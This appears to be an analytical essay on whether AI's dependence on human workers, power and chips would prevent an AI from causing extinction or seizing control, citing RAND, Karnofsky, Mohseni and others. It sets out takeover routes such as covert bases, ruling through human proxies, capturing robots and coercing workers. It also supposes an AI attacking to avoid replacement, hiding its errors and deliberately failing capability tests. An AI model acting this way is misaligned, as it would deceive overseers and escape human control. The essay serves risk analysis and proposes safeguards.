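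Critics think the second premise exaggerates how much an AI would need, because it would not have to keep every data centre going. If 100,000 GPUs survived, each lasted six years, and the AI needed only 1,000 at a time, it could use them in turn for 600 years. Deterioration of the spares would shorten this, but the AI would need electricity before it ran short of chips. Running 1,000 GPUs takes roughly a megawatt, which a solar farm with batteries could supply. A few capable robots might then repair the equipment and scavenge parts to build more robots.

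This makes the threshold for survival much lower than 100 million humanoids. Current robots still cannot meet it, because they struggle to plug in cables reliably and would have to repair one another as well as the solar farm. The argument from dependence is therefore sound for now when applied to an AI that kills everyone and intends to survive. An AI can also take control of people without killing them, so the argument does not apply to every kind of takeover, though people sometimes use it that way.

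### RAND's extinction report

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. A team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

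A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. They could not rule out extinction through disease, though an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They considered the release of extremely powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, but they were unsure how AI would help bring it about, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

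The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control of key cyber-physical systems, in which computers operate physical equipment such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. RAND includes the last item because an AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed in order to reach the remaining survivors. In the disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" before the AI could finish.

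This reasoning fits the climate scenario less well. The gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep warming the planet after the AI had stopped. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for that scenario alone does not include survival without people. Dependence on human maintainers therefore gives people less protection from an AI that does not need to outlive them than from one that does.

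Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He favours fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and research on AI safety. Most of these measures would reduce the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause.

Critics replied that RAND had set the wrong test, because an AI could take control first and acquire machines later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940, for example, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that won a similar surrender would have years to build whatever it lacked, so it would not need all four of RAND's capabilities at the start.

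The reply is right that control requires far less killing than extinction. But when the Germans bombed Rotterdam, they had an invading army on the ground to enforce the surrender. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in 1944, the occupiers brought in German staff to run the trains they needed. An AI without robots would have no staff of its own to send, so it would need some people on its side from the beginning.

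### How could an AI get people to work for it?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to answer this in 2022. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that many AI systems, each about as able as a skilled person working remotely, cooperate to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky takes the computing needed to train the first such system to be 10³⁰ operations, and the computing needed to run one copy to be 10¹⁴ operations a second:

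10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money by trading or writing software, and then pay people to rent servers and buy property. They might also deceive people, blackmail them or promise them good treatment after the takeover. Karnofsky imagines the AIs acquiring a "headquarters" that legally belongs to a human ally, so that the authorities have little reason to investigate. The AIs could then build factories and robots there.

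Karnofsky assumes that the AIs share a goal and can coordinate without anyone stopping them, which is the hardest part. Money is also a fragile basis for power while people run the banks. Once a government discovered the scheme, it could freeze the accounts and cut off the servers, so the AIs would have to stay hidden until they could protect themselves by other means.

Another objection, from AI Impacts, is that an AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. But most of these people already cooperate for wages. An engineer who services chip-making machines does not know who will eventually use the chips. An AI that controlled the companies or governments in charge could leave these arrangements in place, so most workers would not have to decide whether to support it.

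Cotra accepts that AI might take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If AI needs tens of millions of workers, as Cotra guesses it does today, many of them can resist. But in a debate with Lee, Cotra points out that if the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough. Lee doubts the number will fall that far. He thinks an AI could in theory direct a whole society through earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace people, but he doesn't expect people to put up with it.

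The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That judgement predates the strongest models of late 2026. To cause a loss of control, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An AI could acquire all of these abilities without owning a robot.

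### Does being needed give people power?

If an AI depends on human workers, they might refuse to work unless it treats them well. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to ask how long that would protect them. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people gives them a share only if it would otherwise lose more. People can stay as well off as they were before AI only if

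share they need < share of output the AI loses without their work + share of output they can destroy

Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 40% of its output without their work, it gains by leaving them their 10%. If robots reduce that loss to 5%, it gains more by doing without them. Now suppose people could also destroy 8% of its output, perhaps by disconnecting data centres. The AI would then lose 13% in total by refusing them their share, so a bargain acceptable to both sides is possible again. But if the AI's output doubles and people can do no more damage than before, the 8% becomes 4%. The total loss is then 9%, less than the 10% people need.

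Even when the AI needs people, they may get a bad deal. An AI with a strong enough bargaining position would pay them only enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before. Workers who can replace one another have especially little leverage. If ten crews can repair a transformer and one refuses, the AI can hire another, so the crews have leverage only if they all refuse. The only company that knows how to make an essential machine has leverage by itself, but it need not use that leverage to help anyone else.

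In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about an AI far stronger than humanity. If people produce 100 units of goods a year and stop when they lose everything, an AI that takes it all gets 100 units once. An AI that takes 40 units a year has 120 after three years and can keep taking more. A patient AI would therefore be what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat", taking some of what people produce and leaving them enough to keep producing. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the first AI has to leave them more.

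Thompson gives a good reason why a takeover might not end in extinction, but people under an autocrat have still lost control. This protection also lasts only while people produce something worth taking. Thompson's AI would lose interest in human output once machines could supply the same goods with fewer resources. Mohseni's model describes what would follow, when people would depend on the AI caring about them or on still being able to do it serious damage.

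### Would anyone notice the robots?

An AI that meant to rule without people would eventually need machines to replace them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people could see ordinary robots and factories being built and attack them before they were finished. The essay acknowledges that an AI could rule without robots by enslaving people, so the need for robots is a bigger obstacle to killing everyone than to taking over.

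The essay then describes how an AI might get around the problem by first taking over one country in secret, ruling it through human politicians, and building its robots there before attacking the rest of the world. The essay gives a guess of about a year for the construction, but it also says the robot economy would probably need to rival the whole world's. If the country started with 5% of the world's industry and doubled it every year, as in Binder's main estimate for a fully automated economy, it would need more than four years to match the world's present industry. Foreign governments would have plenty of time to notice the growth, though they might take it for an economic boom.

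A better reply to the visibility argument is that an AI may not need to build robots secretly, because companies are already building them openly for profit. Karnofsky expects people to put AI in charge of large numbers of robots, and perhaps weapons, for the same reason. RAND warns that a hostile AI might then need only a software update to use them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that, other things equal, an AI pursuing power could control automated factories and grids much more easily than ones that need human labour. Watching for robot factories would show how much machinery a hostile AI could capture, but not whether any AI intended to capture it.

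While robots are still scarce, an AI that sought independence would probably have to do something unusual. Cotra suggests watching for AIs that try to become more self-sufficient. An AI that secretly acquired its own servers or power supply would be much more suspicious than a company that bought 1,000 robots.

### Could an AI act before it was ready?

The argument from dependence holds only if an AI recognises its own limits. People start wars they cannot win, and an AI could make the same mistake. In Frenos's planning tests, AI models sometimes assumed access they did not have. An AI might likewise wrongly believe it could run a power station because it had read all the manuals.

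An AI with accurate beliefs might still attack even if it would probably fail. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it within a year and gives itself a 10% chance of avoiding this if it waits. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of surviving on its own after an attack, attacking gives it the better chance of survival. Fear that a rival AI will act first could also lead it to attack despite poor odds.

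AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. It also concedes that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. This seems less likely than a patient attempt to gain power, since an AI able to plan an attack on civilisation would presumably know that it needs electricity. But even a failed attack could kill many people, for example if an AI shut down several power grids and then lost its own power. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency plans partly because the risk from unintended failures rises as AI becomes embedded in essential services.

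### A takeover without an attack

People might lose control of machinery without any AI planning it. In a hypothetical example, a regional grid company with 60 control-room operators starts by using AI to forecast demand, while the operators decide what to do. The forecasts are good, so after three years the company lets the AI adjust batteries and power stations within limits. Each shift now needs fewer people, so the company stops replacing those who retire. After ten years, 15 operators are left.

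By then the company has also connected a million home batteries and car chargers. The AI adjusts them every few seconds, which no number of operators could do by hand. These adjustments let the company close several reserve power stations.

In the eleventh year, the regulator wants people back in charge after discovering that the AI has been concealing its errors. In the third year, the company could have managed this by paying some overtime. Now it needs 45 more operators and can train only ten a year, so the change would take four and a half years. The company would also have to reopen the reserve stations and, until they were ready, cut off some customers whenever demand was high. The regulator decides to leave the AI in control and asks the supplier to correct it.

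Every step in this example saved money, and some may have made the supply more reliable. The obstacles to AI control had been skilled grid operators and the spare equipment that let them run the grid, and both disappeared through retirements and closures. A rule requiring certified operators in the control room, as in the United States, would keep some staff in place, but they could lose the skill to run the grid if they only approved the AI's proposals.

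The same thing could happen across an economy. Mohseni cites an argument by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors that governments and companies have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought, a need that automation removes. Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that people could in principle end up disempowered even if no individual AI aimed for it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that technical success in making AI safe is necessary but would not be enough to prevent this.

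Heavy dependence on AI is different from an AI takeover. Banks have been unable to work without computers for decades, and this has not led to computers taking over. A grid company's AI may have no goal beyond balancing supply and demand, and different systems at a thousand companies do not form a single agent that can act against everyone. Owners also have commercial reasons to keep a fallback, since a long blackout is extremely expensive.

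Dependence on an AI is dangerous because it makes the AI hard to disconnect if something goes wrong. In Mohseni's model, people's position weakens as they stand to lose more from a breakdown in cooperation and the AI stands to lose less. The grid company's customers could not manage without the AI, so a hostile AI, or a person who had taken control of it, could demand a great deal before anyone dared to disconnect it.

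Taking back control by force could be even more damaging. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to an AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools built to fight it. The first two would also disrupt the electricity, payments and deliveries that people rely on to stay alive, and would do more harm in a society that had given up its manual controls.

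People who can see their leverage disappearing have a reason to halt automation while they still can, even if continuing could benefit everyone. Mohseni suggests settling binding terms before people lose that leverage, because later terms would reflect the AI's stronger position. Like Cotra, Mohseni wants people to track how far AI still depends on human work, not just what AI can do. Capability tests may be unreliable, because an AI that expects its developers to halt it for being too capable has a reason to do badly on them.

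The grid company should also monitor how much it depends on the AI. It could run the grid without the AI for one day every year, starting with a quiet day in spring, and record how many customers it had to disconnect. This would be harder for an AI to manipulate than a test of its abilities. Operators would also get practice, and if disconnections rose from year to year, the company would see the problem before it closed another reserve station.

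### What each obstacle prevents

The table sorts the main obstacles by how much they would hinder an AI acting against people's wishes.

| Obstacle | Effect on extinction | Effect on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| People are numerous and live almost everywhere | Strong | Weak, because an AI could rule without reaching everyone |
| AI can't maintain its own power supply and chips | Strong if the AI needs to survive | Partial, because it must keep enough people working |
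| An AI's own robot factories would be visible | Moderate, but weak if companies build the robots anyway | Weak, because people can do the work |
| Staff can disconnect the AI and run plants by hand | Moderate, because this can keep dangerous plants out of its control | Strong while staff and equipment remain |
| Mechanical safeguards that software can't change | Limited to certain accidents | Limited, though they weaken threats to wreck equipment |
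| Certification rules, high costs and distrust of AI | None directly | None directly |

The obstacles in the last row still help indirectly by slowing handovers, which preserves manual skills and spare equipment. Better robots weaken the argument from dependence because they bring AI closer to surviving alone. But a company can remove the protection against takeover much sooner, with its current robots or none, by dismissing the last people who know how to run its plant.
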